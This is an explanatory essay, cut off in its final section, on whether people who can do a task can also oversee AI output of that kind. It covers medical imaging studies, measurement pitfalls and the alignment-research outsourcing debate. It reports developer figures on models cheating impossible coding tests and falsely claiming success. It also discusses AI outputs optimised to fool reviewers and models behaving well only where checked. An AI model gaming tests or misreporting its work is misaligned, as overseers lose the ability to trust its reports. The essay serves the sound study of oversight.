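# Does human ability to do a task predict how well AI output can be overseen?

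## The question and how it can be tested

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person decides whether to accept an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. For example, a radiologist confirms or overrules a program's reading of a scan, and a programmer reads code that a language model wrote and either merges it or sends it back. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for such oversight in high-risk uses of AI. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that reliably detecting the system's errors is crucial to oversight. Whoever decides whether to accept the output is called the overseer, and another AI model can also fill this role.

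A common view is that people supervise an AI well when it does work they could do themselves, and badly when it finds patterns no person can see. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, has a section headed "Oversight Requires Competence". Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Variation in Verification* that developers often use the strongest model they can get to check AI answers, because they assume that a model better at solving a problem is also better at checking answers to it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike describes a worrying consequence in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*: AI systems keep taking on harder tasks, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise to match. Researchers looking for ways around this call their subject scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable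 Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires.

A testable version of the rule is that the better people are at a task, the better they can tell right AI outputs from wrong ones. It could fail in two ways. People might be able to check work they couldn't do themselves. For example, hardly anyone could find the prime factors of a very large number, but anyone with a computer can multiply the proposed factors and see whether the product matches. People might also make poor checkers of tasks they do well, because they are in a hurry or because the AI's answer has already swayed them.

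### Substitution and pattern-finding beyond humans

*Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* (Evans and Snead, 2024) lists grading among the current roles of human pathologists. An AI that grades tumours on tissue slides is therefore a case of substitution, meaning that it does work competent people already do. In such cases, the overseer can, at least in principle, redo the work and compare the results.

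Pattern-finding beyond humans means that an AI draws conclusions from data in which people see nothing. For example, the Radiomics-based Early Detection Model (REDMOD) uses hundreds of measurements of tissue texture and structure from an ordinary abdominal CT scan to flag pancreatic cancer before any mass is visible. According to Mayo Clinic, where researchers developed the model, doctors had originally read all the scans in the validation study as normal, including those of patients later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* reports that REDMOD flagged 73.0% of the scans from these patients in the test group, at a median of 475 days before diagnosis. Radiologists who read the same scans picked out 38.9%.

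That 38.9% shows that the border is blurred. Some of those hits may have been lucky guesses, but specialists evidently could see something in a fair number of scans that had passed as normal, so part of what REDMOD does is work that a radiologist on the alert can also do. Even within this one task, the size of that part varies with how long before diagnosis the scan was taken. On scans from more than two years before diagnosis, the radiologists' share fell to 23.0%, against 68.0% for the model.

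Pathology has the same mixture. Some programs grade tumours, and the review *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes others that infer gene mutations from the same routinely stained slides. Detecting those mutations would normally take a separate molecular test. The question of whether people can oversee AI therefore has to be asked about particular outputs, rather than about "medical AI" or even one product.

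### Measuring the two abilities

An overseer's ability to do a task is how often they get it right without seeing the AI's output. Their ability to check it is how well they tell right AI outputs from wrong ones. To measure either, a researcher must establish the correct answer, or ground truth, independently of both the AI and the overseer.

Measuring how well an overseer can check AI outputs requires two numbers. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the acceptance rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer accepts. Neither is enough alone, because an overseer could get a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything, or a perfect acceptance rate by accepting everything, without looking at any of the outputs.

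Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 5% are wrong, and the overseer has a catch rate of 80% and an acceptance rate of 90%.

| | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer accepts | 855 | 10 | 865 |
| Overseer rejects | 95 | 40 | 135 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Of the 865 outputs the overseer accepts, 10 are wrong, or about one in 87. Without any check, one in 20 would be wrong. Of the 135 outputs the overseer rejects, 95, or about seven in ten, are right. The overseer rejects four fifths of wrong outputs and only a tenth of right ones, but right outputs outnumber wrong ones nineteen to one, so most rejections are mistakes. If the AI improved until only 1% of its outputs were wrong, and the overseer's two rates stayed the same, the overseer would accept 2 wrong outputs, and 99 of the 107 rejections would be mistakes.

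Counting correct verdicts can mislead. The overseer in the table gives 895 correct verdicts in 1,000, but someone who accepted every output would give 950. Zhou and colleagues instead average the two rates, a measure called balanced accuracy. The overseer scores 85% on this measure, and someone who accepts everything scores 50%, the same as a coin flip.

An overseer can catch more errors by also rejecting more right outputs, so even the two rates together need careful interpretation. Langer and colleagues explain this with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person can detect errors) from response bias (how readily they report an error, given the evidence they perceive). In the theory's simplest version, an overseer who catches 90% of errors and accepts 80% of right outputs has the same sensitivity as the overseer in the table. This more cautious overseer would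 let 5 errors through instead of 10, but would wrongly reject 190 right outputs instead of 95. A study that reported only catch rates would rank the cautious overseer higher, even though the two detect errors equally well and differ only in how readily they report them.

Studies of people who take advice from AI use different words for the same quantities. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 such experiments. It defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which lowers the catch rate, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, which lowers the acceptance rate. Thirteen of the studies report over-reliance and only eight report under-reliance, though some of the rest use related measures that cover both.

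The ability to do a task and the ability to judge answers to it are easiest to measure separately when the overseer is a language model. Zhou and colleagues had each of 15 models attempt every problem 64 times, and took the share of correct attempts as its ability to do. The same models then judged answers that they and the others had written, usually eight from each model per problem, four right and four wrong when enough of each were available. A radiologist can't read the same scan 64 times without remembering it, so studies of people have to estimate ability to do from many different cases, which makes the estimate noisier. The even split between right and wrong answers is also chosen for convenience. If only 5% of outputs are wrong, as may happen in real work, the measured rates of correct judgment still apply only if overseers stay as alert when errors are rare.

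### Three comparisons that can test the claim

If the claim holds, at least one of the two rates should improve as ability to do the task increases, without the other getting worse. To test this, researchers need to vary that ability by changing the outputs, the overseers or the task.

Changing the outputs means taking one AI and one group of overseers, and comparing how well these people check outputs they could have produced with how well they check outputs they could not. A study of breast screening makes this comparison with cancers that doctors can and cannot yet see. The software, its display of findings, and the people's habits and training all stay fixed, which makes the comparison attractive. Of the three comparisons, it is also the closest to the everyday version of the rule, which contrasts substitution with pattern-finding. But the two sets of outputs will differ in more than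 visibility, since a cancer that no one can see is usually also an earlier one, and the AI may be right about it less often. The comparison also cannot show whether better training would help, because everyone's ability to do the task is close to zero on the invisible cases.

The most direct way to test whether ability to do a task is linked to ability to check it is to give different overseers the same outputs and see whether those who do the task better alone also check better. Everyone faces the same errors, so differences between outputs can't affect the comparison. This test still cannot show that skill causes good checking, because skilled people may also be more careful or have seen more bad software. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) gives a reason to expect a loose link at most. It finds that skill at working with an AI is separate from skill at solving problems alone and only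 moderately correlated with it, so the best solo performers are likely but not certain to remain the best when everyone works with an AI.

The range of participants matters, because differences in ability among specialists who all passed the same examinations may be too small to reveal much. By contrast, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or online crowd workers, and in 45% of the studies the task was unrelated to the participants' knowledge. Anthropic describes a design that avoids this problem by choosing tasks at which human specialists succeed and unaided non-experts fail. The non-experts then act as overseers, and researchers use the specialists' knowledge to measure how well they did.

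Comparing oversight across different tasks lets a researcher cover nearly the whole range of human ability, because people beat AI systems at some tasks and lose badly at others. No group of overseers at a single task would vary as much. The weakness is that tasks also differ in other ways, such as whether an answer can be tested quickly and how much time overseers have for each item. As people's ability falls from one task to the next, the capability gap, meaning how much better the AI is than its overseer, will often grow too, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

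Results from a handful of tasks also might not hold for others. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), language models checked other language models. On trivia questions, checkers tended to detect errors better the more capable they were relative to the model they checked (a correlation of 0.63). On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, the correlation was 0.12 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A researcher who had tested only one of these question sets could have drawn a general conclusion that the other did not support.

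All three comparisons test whether oversight improves with ability, but someone deciding whether to rely on a human check also needs to know what share of errors it will catch. If novices caught 20% of errors and experts caught 40%, ability would predict oversight, but the experts would still miss most of the errors.

### How a test can mislead

The ground truth may contain the same human limits that the test is about. Evans and Snead note that the usual ground truth in pathology is a pathologist's diagnosis, and that pathologists disagree. They cite a review of 116 studies in which a second reader's report differed from the first in a median of 18.3% of cases, and differed in a major way in 5.9%. They also describe an AI for screening colon biopsies whose developers rechecked its most confident "false positives" and found that several were correct and the labels were wrong.

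When an AI finds patterns that humans can't see, using human judgment as the ground truth can reverse a result. Imagine that an AI flags 100 scans as cancerous. Twenty contain a cancer that doctors can see, 30 contain a cancer that nobody can see yet, and 50 are healthy. The overseer accepts the 20 visible cancers and rejects the other 80 flags. If the ground truth is what a panel of doctors noticed, the AI was wrong 80 times, and the overseer accepted every correct flag and rejected every wrong one. If the ground truth is what happened to the patients, the AI was right 50 times, and the overseer accepted only 40% of the correct flags. The REDMOD researchers used patient outcomes. They counted a scan as pre-diagnostic if the patient later received a cancer diagnosis, and as a control only after at least three years of follow-up without one. If they had relied on the original readings, every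 cancer that REDMOD found would have counted as a false alarm.

A less obvious problem arises when a study uses the same cases to measure both ability and the benefit of AI. Suppose four equally good radiologists each get 8 scans in 10 right on average. They read ten scans without help and, by chance, score 6, 7, 9 and 10. Once they have forgotten the scans, they read them again with an AI that has no effect. Each radiologist's expected score is still 8, so the one who scored 6 would appear to gain two points from the AI, and the one who scored 10 would appear to lose two. Plotting these expected gains against the first scores would give a perfect straight line, wrongly suggesting that AI helps weak radiologists and harms strong ones.

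Statisticians call this regression to the mean: an unusually good or bad result owes something to luck, and luck does not repeat on demand. It does its damage here because the first score enters the calculation twice, once as the measure of ability and once as the starting point for the gain. Write *u* for a radiologist's true rate of error without the AI, *a* for the true rate with it, and *e* for the luck in measuring *u*. The slope that the researcher wants, of benefit on unaided error, is Cov(*u* − *a*, *u*) / Var(*u*). When the same cases serve for both measurements, the slope that comes out is

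[Cov(*u* − *a*, *u*) + Var(*e*)] / [Var(*u*) + Var(*e*)].

Because *u* does not vary among the four radiologists, both terms that contain it are zero. The slope is therefore Var(*e*) / Var(*e*), which is exactly 1 and due entirely to luck.

The researcher can avoid this problem by ranking the radiologists on one set of scans and measuring each one's gain on another. On the new scans, all four radiologists, including the one who had scored 6, can expect 8 without the AI and 8 with it, so their expected gain is zero. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) used separate cases in a study of chest X-rays and found no significant link, whereas reusing the cases would have produced a highly significant slope of 0.357. Even with separate cases, Var(*e*) remains in the denominator and flattens any true slope, so a study with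 few cases per person can miss a real link unless the analysis corrects for the noise.

Reusing cases can also make people's ability to do a task look like a better predictor of their ability to check it than it is. Someone who has just worked through a problem and happened to get it right will spot a wrong AI answer to it, perhaps by remembering their own. This shows only that people recognise an answer they already know. Researchers need new cases to test whether people who are good at a kind of task can check new outputs of that kind.

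Errors also change as AI systems improve. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the model Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, although its own mathematical ability was the same in both cases. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. Strong models more often made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it to a wrong answer. A catch rate therefore applies only to a particular overseer and AI, and goes out of date when the developer replaces the AI. Two studies of equally able overseers can reach opposite conclusions because they used different AI systems.

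The order in which people see things also matters. If the AI's answer is on the screen from the start, researchers can't tell whether an overseer who agrees with it checked it or copied it, and they can't afterwards measure how well that person would have done on the case alone. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review had people answer first, then showed them the AI's advice and let them change their answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four results that are informative under this procedure. Either the person is right at first and the AI wrong, or the person is wrong and the AI right, and in both situations the person can keep their answer or switch to the AI's. Cases where the two agreed from the start are little help in judging whether the person can tell good advice from bad.

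Having people answer before they see the AI's output is good for measurement, but much real oversight doesn't work this way, because the AI is there to avoid doing the work twice. Catch rates in such experiments are probably higher than they would be in a busy department. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* describes errors pathologists made with the AI's suggestion in view. Across eight AI-assisted reviews of 115 cases, the pathologists missed a carcinoma 35 times, and in 19 of those instances the AI was also wrong. Those 19 errors came from only six cases, and in four of the six, pathologists had made the correct diagnosis when they reviewed the slides without the AI. They could do the task but failed to check the AI's wrong answer. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite available evidence against it.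 If a test had shown everyone the AI's answer first, these pathologists would have appeared unable to recognise the cancers.

The most common shortcut is to treat the accuracy of people's final decisions when they work with an AI as a measure of how well they check it. Sixteen of the 22 reviewed experiments reported this accuracy. Suppose two people accept everything from an AI that is right 95% of the time. Working alone, one gets 80% right and the other 60%. With the AI, both get 95% right, a gain of 15 points for the first and 35 for the second, though neither has caught a single error. The overseer from the table catches 80% of errors. If that person redoes each of the 135 rejected items alone and gets 80% of them right, the final accuracy is 96.3%. This is only 1.3 points higher than for the people who caught no errors, a difference that many experiments would be too small to detect.

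Several researchers have proposed ways to break down the combined figure. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's results with those of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. It separates the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell one case from another. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) splits the benefit of AI help into the value of the information the AI adds to what the person already knew and a penalty for misusing that information. For example, a person might treat the AI's opinion as independent confirmation when it rests on the same evidence as their own. Under either framework, a team's accuracy can rise because the AI improved, even if the person checks its output no better than before, or worse.

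## Four ways to check an output, and how much skill each needs

How much an overseer's own ability matters depends on how they check the output. They can redo the task and compare answers, inspect the evidence or reasoning behind the output, run an independent test on it, or rely on the AI system's measured record. People often combine these. For example, a radiologist may look at a spot that a program marked, form an opinion about it, and consider how often the program raises false alarms.

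### Redoing the task

Redoing the task takes the most skill, because the overseer judges the AI's answer against their own. A simple model illustrates how this affects the two rates, though its numbers do not come from any experiment.

Suppose each question has one right answer. The overseer answers each one without looking at the AI's answer, then accepts the AI's answer if the two match and rejects it otherwise. The overseer is right with probability *p*. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer with probability *c*.

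If the AI is right, the answers match only when the overseer is right too, so the acceptance rate is *p*. If the AI is wrong, the overseer accepts the error only when they are also wrong (probability 1 − *p*) and make the same mistake (probability *c*), so the catch rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*.

| Overseer's ability to do the task (*p*) | Chance of repeating the AI's error (*c*) | Acceptance rate | Catch rate |
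|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 1 (yes/no question) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 1 (yes/no question) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

From the first row to the second, ability falls by two thirds, but the catch rate only drops from 97% to 79%. The weak overseer still catches most errors because their answers seldom match the AI's, whether the AI is right or wrong. Low ability shows up first in the acceptance rate, because the overseer rejects many right answers. Out of 1,000 outputs of which 5% are wrong, this person would reject 665 right ones to catch about 40 wrong ones. Among the outputs they accept, 3.6% would still be wrong, which is not much better than the 5% without any check. In practice, someone who disagreed this often with a system that is usually right would probably start deferring to it, and then the catch rate would fall too.

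Yes/no questions require more skill from the overseer. There is only one wrong answer, so two parties who are both wrong must agree, which means *c* is 1 and both rates equal *p*. More generally, redoing the task helps only if the overseer accepts a larger share of right outputs than of wrong ones, which requires *p* to be greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is about 23% when *c* is 0.3, and 50% on a yes/no question.

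In the model, the overseer is equally accurate on the questions the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. This is optimistic, because questions that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. If the strong overseer were right on only 60% of the questions that the AI gets wrong, the catch rate would be 88% instead of 97%. The value of *c* can also rise, for instance if the AI learned from answers by people with the same blind spots as the overseer, or if the overseer saw the AI's answer before working out their own.

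Redoing the task means someone does all the work again, which removes much of the reason for using the AI. It also works badly for some tasks. For example, two good programs for the same job will rarely be identical, so a mismatch means little until someone judges which differences matter.

### Inspecting the evidence or the reasoning

An overseer can check the evidence or reasoning behind an AI's answer instead of producing their own. A lawyer can look up the cases that a language model cites, and a mathematician can read its proof line by line. This is usually quicker and can take less skill. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives an example from programming. People are not very good at finding all the bugs in a piece of code, but a programmer can easily confirm a bug if a second language model points to the line and gives an input that triggers it.

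Without such a pointer, inspection may require nearly as much skill as the work itself. *Ascertaining Learning* calls a check bounded if it confirms an answer locally and with little effort, without reconstructing it. Other checks are unbounded, such as choosing between an exponential and a logistic model of growth, or judging whether a step in a proof is valid or merely plausible. These can take even more competence than the work did, because "a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid". The paper cites research in which undergraduates judged whether purported proofs proved a theorem. Their accuracy could be poor, and they sometimes relied on format, use of symbols or apparent authority instead of the logic. People also can't rely on noticing when they lack the skill to check something, since other studies the paper cites found only a weak correlation between how well people thought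 they understood technical material and how well they did.

Explanations can make errors harder to catch, because a fluent explanation of a wrong answer is persuasive for the same reasons as a fluent explanation of a right one. Readers who follow an argument step by step also tend to look for faults in the steps they are given. If the argument overlooks a case, they have to think of that case themselves, as they would if they were writing the argument. Some explanations give the reader little they can judge. If a program flags a normal-looking scan because of hundreds of measurements of tissue texture, a doctor can read the measurements but can't tell from them whether the patient has cancer.

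### Running an independent test

Some answers can be checked with a test that works no matter who runs it. For example, 8,633 is the product of two primes. The simplest way to find them is to try dividing by each prime in turn, and the first that divides evenly is the 24th, 89. But checking the answer 89 × 97 takes only one multiplication.

The gap widens quickly as numbers grow. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, considers two primes with 1,000 digits each. Multiplying them by the method taught in school takes about a million single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in a split second. Finding them from their product by trial division might require testing more than 10⁹⁹⁶ primes. Much better methods exist, but Cook still describes finding the factors as practically impossible, and internet security depends on that difficulty.

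The test is also decisive, because if a number is the product of two primes, no other pair of whole numbers greater than 1 multiplies to it. Anyone with a computer can therefore catch every wrong answer and accept every right one, even with practically no ability to do the task. If they checked by redoing the task instead, they would reject every answer, including the right ones.

This example is related to the P versus NP question in computer science. Theorists count a problem as easy if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes/no problems that are easy to solve, and NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check. For example, "Does this number have a factor between 2 and 1,000?" is in NP because the factor is the proof. Everything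 in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem directly. The open question is whether the two classes are the same, meaning that whenever a solution is easy to check, it is also easy to find. Most computer scientists believe they are different, but proving this would not show that factoring is hard.

Leike's talk mentions the belief that P ≠ NP as the classic case of evaluation being easier than generation. But NP consists, by definition, of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP means that some of these problems are hard to solve. It doesn't establish how much of the work that people want from AI is in this category. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Leike's more everyday example is that signing your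 name is easier than telling whether a given scribble is your signature.

In practice, an overseer can avoid many such cases by rejecting whatever they can't follow and asking for a clearer version. For example, someone who wants a program that stops can insist on one that obviously stops. This lowers the acceptance rate but protects the catch rate. It works well when the AI's output is just hard to follow, and less well when training has made bad outputs look obviously fine.

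Tests also tend to be better at revealing faults than at ruling them out, because a program can run successfully a thousand times and still have a bug. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but checking that it works properly is quick. That is true of what a visitor can see, but not of whether the site stores passwords safely. *Ascertaining Learning* gives some partial tests from mathematics, such as checking that a probability lies between 0 and 1 or that an answer has a sensible order of magnitude. These catch certain errors with almost no effort, but many wrong answers pass them.

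Much ordinary work has no short, decisive test. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives several examples in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). A single biology paper may show signs of invented data or statistical tricks, but it does not contain enough information to establish whether its main result is right. A client who receives a large piece of code from a contractor could in principle use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a specification. But writing down exactly what the client wants can take as much work as writing the code. Someone choosing a fridge can't test which is best by their own long-term values, because they can't state those values precisely. One commenter objected that choosing a fridge is not a hard problem in the computer scientist's sense, since nobody has defined it well enough to count as one.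 That seems right, but it also means that computer science can't reassure the buyer.

Running a good test takes little skill, but choosing one takes more. Someone has to know that passing the test implies what the overseer wants to establish, and has to stop the AI from passing by other means. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own figures on cheating and false reports of success. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported having completed such tasks in 29% of samples. An overseer who checked only whether the tests passed would have accepted any successful cheat.

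### Relying on the system's record

An overseer can also accept an output because the same system has usually been right about similar cases. This takes no ability to do the task. A doctor who sees nothing in a scan flagged by REDMOD, the pancreatic cancer model, can still know how often the model detected future cancers and how often it flagged healthy people in its validation study.

From a record alone, an overseer can judge whether to trust a class of outputs but not which of them are wrong, and accepting the whole class catches no errors. A more detailed record is more useful. Suppose the AI labels four fifths of its outputs "confident", and 99% of these are right, compared with 79% of the rest, for 95% overall. An overseer who accepts only the confident outputs would catch 84% of the errors while accepting 83% of the right answers. These figures are invented, and few systems may sort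 their own errors this well, but an overseer could get these results without knowing anything about the subject.

The skill and effort go into measuring the record. Someone has to establish the correct answer for many cases, because confirming a low error rate requires a large sample. Even if 300 randomly chosen outputs all turn out to be right, the true error rate could plausibly be 1%. The correct answers can also take years to emerge, as they did in the REDMOD study.

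A record becomes unreliable when the new cases differ from the measured ones. The patients may be older, the developer may have updated the model, or users may have started giving it harder work. Individual outputs may still look normal, so an overseer who relies only on the record may not notice the problem until someone measures performance again.

### The dispute over outsourcing alignment research

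Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Human researchers are few and slow, so some hope that AI systems will do much of this research. People would then have to tell good research from bad without necessarily being able to produce it themselves.

In the 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation as a very general principle, and that this holds for alignment research too. In the talk, Leike adds that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never have played in, and that buyers can choose between smartphones they couldn't have built. If alignment research were an exception, anyone with a good idea would struggle to convince colleagues, and the field would have to wait for everyone to have the same idea independently.

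Leike hopes that AI assistants will point out possible flaws, since people may not find them all unaided, and that people will confirm the real ones, as with the bug in the code. People could then accept research if it has no flaws that they would recognise when shown. Leike concedes that AI systems would have an incentive to produce proposals that look good to people but have fundamental, hard-to-find flaws, and says a core difficulty is knowing which tasks are within people's reach.

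Wentworth thinks this difficulty defeats the principle, and argues in a comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment* that selecting research that looks promising to a human reviewer also selects for whatever fools the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. For example, a reviewer might catch 99% of the flawed papers that colleagues write in good faith. But if an AI learned to predict the reviewer's verdicts and submitted only papers that would pass, the same reviewer, no less skilled, would catch none of its flawed papers.

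Wentworth expanded the case in 2023, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*. The post starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green and some in transparent ink. The expert cannot make the client understand that this is impossible. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main obstacle whenever people outsource thinking they couldn't do themselves. Such clients may ask for the wrong thing or misunderstand what they receive. They may also hire the wrong person, because it takes some expertise to tell experts from confident people who know no more than the client. And they can't improve the work by trial and error if they can't see that it has failed.

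Wentworth thinks better user interfaces could prevent many such mistakes, but only if the designer is an expert in the subject or works closely with one. Otherwise the designer won't know which mistakes to guard against. The best remedy is for clients to learn the subject. They don't need to master it, since Wentworth expects each bit of understanding to make them somewhat better at outsourcing. On this view, the ability to check work should rise steadily with the ability to do it, which is the claim in dispute.

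A reviewer of the post replied that it does not fully address the main source of hope, that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, the reviewer argued, marketplaces of ideas would not work, and someone who solved alignment would be no more likely to convince people than someone with a wrong solution. The reviewer still thought outsourcing was safe only for developers who moved one step at a time and had strong protections against deception. A reckless company could ask its AI about alignment and follow reckless advice.

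Like Leike's point about convincing colleagues, this reply is stronger evidence about how often people accept good ideas than about how often they reject bad ones. If people often adopt good ideas that they did not think of, their acceptance rate for good ideas must be well above zero. That does not show that they reject most bad ideas, since researchers can be easy to convince of both.

In a 2024 post, Wentworth traces the disagreement to a more basic one with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who Wentworth thinks sees checking as generally easy. Wentworth believes that most things in an ordinary house, from the keyboard to the carpet, are worse than they should be in ways the buyer never noticed and would have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix problems that buyers don't notice. A commenter answered that buyers have limited time and only need a product that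 improves their lives, even if a long investigation would reveal flaws. So the two sides partly disagree about how thorough a check needs to be. A buyer can tolerate an unnoticed defect in a water bottle, but one in the argument that a powerful AI is safe could be disastrous. Wentworth thinks the claim about household goods could be tested, but that this would take a lot of work because it would mean researching many products in depth. For now, both sides rely heavily on analogies like these.

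They also differ about trial and error. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike, who now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argues that developers can adapt their safeguards step by step as the models change. This answers the worry that everything has to work the first time, provided that developers notice the failures, but Wentworth is concerned about failures they would miss.

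### Judging the output and judging the process

Part of this dispute comes from assuming that the overseer has only the output to go on. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, you could read it and try to follow the physics, or look into its authors' reputation and how it was peer reviewed. Redoing, inspecting and testing all focus on the output, while a measured record is evidence about the process.

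The two kinds of evidence depend on each other. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detail is convincing only because Bob probably couldn't invent so much without contradicting himself. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would prove very little. Similarly, a manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but not bugs an employee has deliberately hidden. The review is adequate as long as the manager has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding any.

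This explains why people who judge one another's work well may not judge AI output as well. Plausible but unsound ideas probably outnumber sound ones for human researchers too, but a colleague is usually trying to get the right answer, and reviewers rely on this more than they may realise. Reviewers may have less evidence that an AI is acting in good faith, so they need to be better at judging the output itself.

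Researchers can try to fill the gap by studying how AI systems behave. For example, if people can mark physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, researchers can train a model on the first level and see how well its performance carries over to the second. The result gives some evidence about the third level, unless the model is deliberately behaving well where people can check.

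Carlsmith expects some types of research to be much harder to judge than others. Work that aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text, is the easiest to evaluate. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people have to interpret results, but they can check their interpretations against experiments and mathematics, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, can't be checked this way at the time it has to be judged. People can only think and argue about it, and they often go on disagreeing. Alignment research includes all three types. Carlsmith's plan is to automate the experimental part first, then use it to test better ways of evaluating the conceptual part. Giving the overseer help from AI, such as through debate between AIs, might work only up to a point. Carlsmith doubts that a large team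 of typical online crowd workers could judge new work in string theory, even with the task split up and AI systems arguing each side.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* was less hopeful, arguing that alignment research might simply be harder to automate than research that makes AI more capable, however much effort people put into it. In the commenter's view, companies can ultimately judge capabilities research by objective measures such as revenue, and can recover from its failures, whereas alignment depends on human judgement that may be wrong.

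### Research without clear tests

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, develop this worry in detail. They call a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with proving a theorem, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to supervise. For example, people recognise a picture of a bus at once, even though it is hard to define exactly what makes it one. Supervision becomes difficult when human judgement on a fuzzy task is systematically flawed. For instance, researchers may have to decide what an honesty test on today's models implies about a more advanced model that they cannot safely test in the real situation.

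People already do these tasks, so an AI that took them over would be a case of substitution. By the everyday rule, people should be able to supervise it well. The paper gives reasons to expect the opposite, even if the AI is not trying to sabotage anything. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that human researchers are unlikely to make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an AI might give a file a name that reveals the subject of a test to the model being tested. AI systems can also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for any human to follow.

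Even a reviewer who judged every paper correctly could combine their evidence wrongly. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the papers were independent, the chance that all ten were misleading would be one in ten billion. If they all relied on the same assumption, and that assumption had a 10% chance of being false, the chance would be one in ten. Papers by copies of one model may well share assumptions that nobody has noticed. In the redo-and-compare model, a high value of *c* represents shared mistakes of this kind.

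Science has often recovered from bad judgement by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an "aether", and physicists abandoned the idea only after experiments and Einstein's special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks a safe way to recover like this, because people might learn that a safety assessment was wrong from the behaviour of a dangerous system already in use. Leike's step-by-step approach is most convincing while models are too weak to do great harm and their failures are easy to see. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this is broadly the situation now, since misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, as are many of the models' research errors.

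The argument is therefore mainly a forecast, and its figures on cheating come from coding tasks, where people can tell that a model has cheated. The paper proposes experiments that could test the argument. In one, non-specialists would receive different kinds of help in judging work that specialists can evaluate reliably, and researchers would treat the specialists' verdicts as correct. One kind of help is to break a question into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect some of these to remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree, so this helps only if each piece is easier to judge than the whole. They consider it an open question whether that is true of alignment research.

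## Testing one AI on both kinds of output: breast cancers doctors can and cannot yet see

Breast screening lets researchers compare how the same people check one AI on findings that doctors make themselves and on findings that they don't. In the UK's National Health Service (NHS), two trained readers examine each woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration for a decision. Some centres also send cases to arbitration when both readers want a recall.

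Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied what would happen if an AI made by Google replaced the second reader. They took the mammograms of 50,000 women from the archives of two London screening centres. They excluded some with incomplete records and those the AI couldn't process, such as images of women with implants, which left 45,602. Because the scans were old, the researchers knew which women had received a cancer diagnosis in the following 39 months.

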